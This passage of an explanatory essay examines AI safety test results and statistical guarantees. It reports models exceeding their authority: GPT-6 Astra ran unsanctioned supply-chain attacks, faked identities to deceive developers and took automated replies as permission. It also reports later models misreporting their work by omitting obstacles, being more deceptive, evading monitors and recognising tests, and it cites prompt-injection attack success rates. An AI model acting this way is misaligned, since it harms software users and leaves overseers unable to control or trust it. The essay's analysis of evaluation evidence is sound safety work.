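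thezvi considers the list a large improvement but doubts that completing it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe, and he worries about relying on a list of risks that people have thought of. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned the attempt for strategic reasons. This would give developers much more data. If containment stops 99% of escapes, there are a hundred attempts to learn from for every success.

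### What an attack rate of 29.2% means

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in a simulation on a security task with a limited scope. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

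The result shows that Astra can fail in this way without anyone asking it to. The worst-case failure rate over any set of situations that includes this scenario is at least the model's true rate in it, so the result rules out a worst-case guarantee for the model without its classifiers. Unclear instructions don't fully explain the attacks. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

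To estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, a reader would have to multiply the figure by the share of tasks that resemble the scenario and by the chance that OpenAI's safeguards fail. If one task in a million resembled it and the safeguards always failed, this scenario alone would cause about 2.9 attacks in ten million tasks, roughly a thousand times the coding agent's target rate for data loss.

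AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Similar behavior has happened outside a simulation, though with a different model. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and it later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

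The figure also doesn't show that Astra is less aligned than Sol overall. OpenAI calls Astra the better aligned model, and its own tests support that view. OpenAI modelled one test on the Hugging Face incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. In another, described in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the security company Socket, OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks and counted severe warning flags.

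| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's supply-chain scenario | Attack in 29.2% of runs | Attack in 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident | Exceeded its authority in 0% of runs | Exceeded its authority in 48% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks | 34 severe flags | 73 severe flags |

All three results can be correct, because a model can improve on most tasks and get worse on a few. Even within the coding simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A customer should give the most weight to the test closest to the intended use, so a customer whose agent will publish code has good reason to worry about the result in the first row.

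### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to check back before going beyond its task.

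The decision shows which failures mattered to OpenAI, and the evidence was a comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Jain's published remarks give no figure for the safety threshold, but they do describe a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

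OpenAI next released two GPT-6.2 models, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. In passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released them anyway, so a regression in honest reporting was not enough by itself to stop a release. Perhaps this regression was smaller than the earlier one, or OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because it exceeded its scope. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them, so its similar scores are weaker evidence than GPT-6 Astra's.

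OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's standard as a safety review at each stage, in which OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. An outsider can't calculate a failure rate from this standard. But OpenAI gave up a planned release to apply it, which is better evidence that the reviews affect its decisions than a policy document alone.

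### Common misreadings

A system's risk in some cases can be much higher than its benchmark average. In a 2025 contest with 22 models, attacks on AI agents succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The figure depends on the averaging method, since dividing the roughly 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. Instructions hidden in websites, files or emails succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Attackers can also try repeatedly. On a selected set of attacks, a single try succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, and at least one of ten tries nearly always succeeded. A company whose agent reads strangers' files would badly underestimate its risk if it planned for 12.7%.

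Finding no failures in a test does not prove that a system is safe. Astra never exceeded its authority in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, but even 100 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% in that test. They would be even weaker evidence about other scenarios, as AISI's result for the same model shows. Developers also know about past incidents and can prepare for them. AISI considers tests based on past incidents valuable but calls spotting new kinds of failure an urgent, open technical question.

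Percentages with a decimal place can also look more precise than they are. If AISI had run each model 48 times, which would fit both of its figures, Astra would have attacked in 14 runs and Sol in three. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. The difference between the models would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody could say with confidence that Astra attacks four or five times as often. Comparing such rates therefore requires knowing the number of runs.

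Finally, a developer may apply a guarantee to a setting where nobody tested it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. The old results may have been accurate for shorter tasks, but they were poor evidence about longer ones.

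### What the company can claim for its coding agent

Suppose the company has now collected its evidence. It ran the agent on copies of customers' systems, using 110 million tasks drawn at random from recent customer requests. A checker that covers remote databases found no unauthorized destruction of data. Testers attacked the agent for 300 hours without causing a failure. The company also had a deliberately unsafe version try to destroy data 300 times on test machines, and each time either the approval screen or the backups saved the data.

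With 95% confidence, the random tests limit the agent's own failure rate to 2.7 in 100 million. The 300 induced failures limit the share that gets past both defenses to 1%, also with 95% confidence. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The strongest claim the company can make is therefore:

"With 90% confidence, at most 2.7 in ten billion tasks like those our customers recently sent will end in a permanent, unauthorized loss of data, provided our defenses stop the agent's real failures as reliably as they stopped the ones we induced."

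This is a high-probability guarantee, and for ordinary tasks it matches the company's target rate. It falls well short for the full range of tasks the company chose, which includes tasks written by attackers. The 300 hours of searching are still consistent with 1,000 failures if 10,000 outsiders each spend ten hours on attacks, and about ten of those failures would become permanent losses even if the defenses stopped 99%. The company accepts one permanent loss in ten years. It would need 3,000 hours of searching without a failure to reduce the ten losses to one, and attackers would still look for failures that the defenses miss.

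The company hasn't shown that it meets its limit on mass losses either. It needs separate evidence that failures won't occur together, or that it can restore thousands of databases at once. It should also repeat some of its tests with and without clues that they are tests, in case the agent behaves better when it recognizes one. For triggers that testers can't produce, it has to rely on backups that the agent can't reach, and it should have outsiders try to break into those backups.

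The company shouldn't give the agent access to live hospital records until it has this evidence. In the meantime, the company can reasonably sell the agent for low-stakes work on copies of projects, with a person approving every change. But clean logs from that work would not be evidence of how the agent behaves when it can reach live data, so the company would have to test that separately before removing the restriction.
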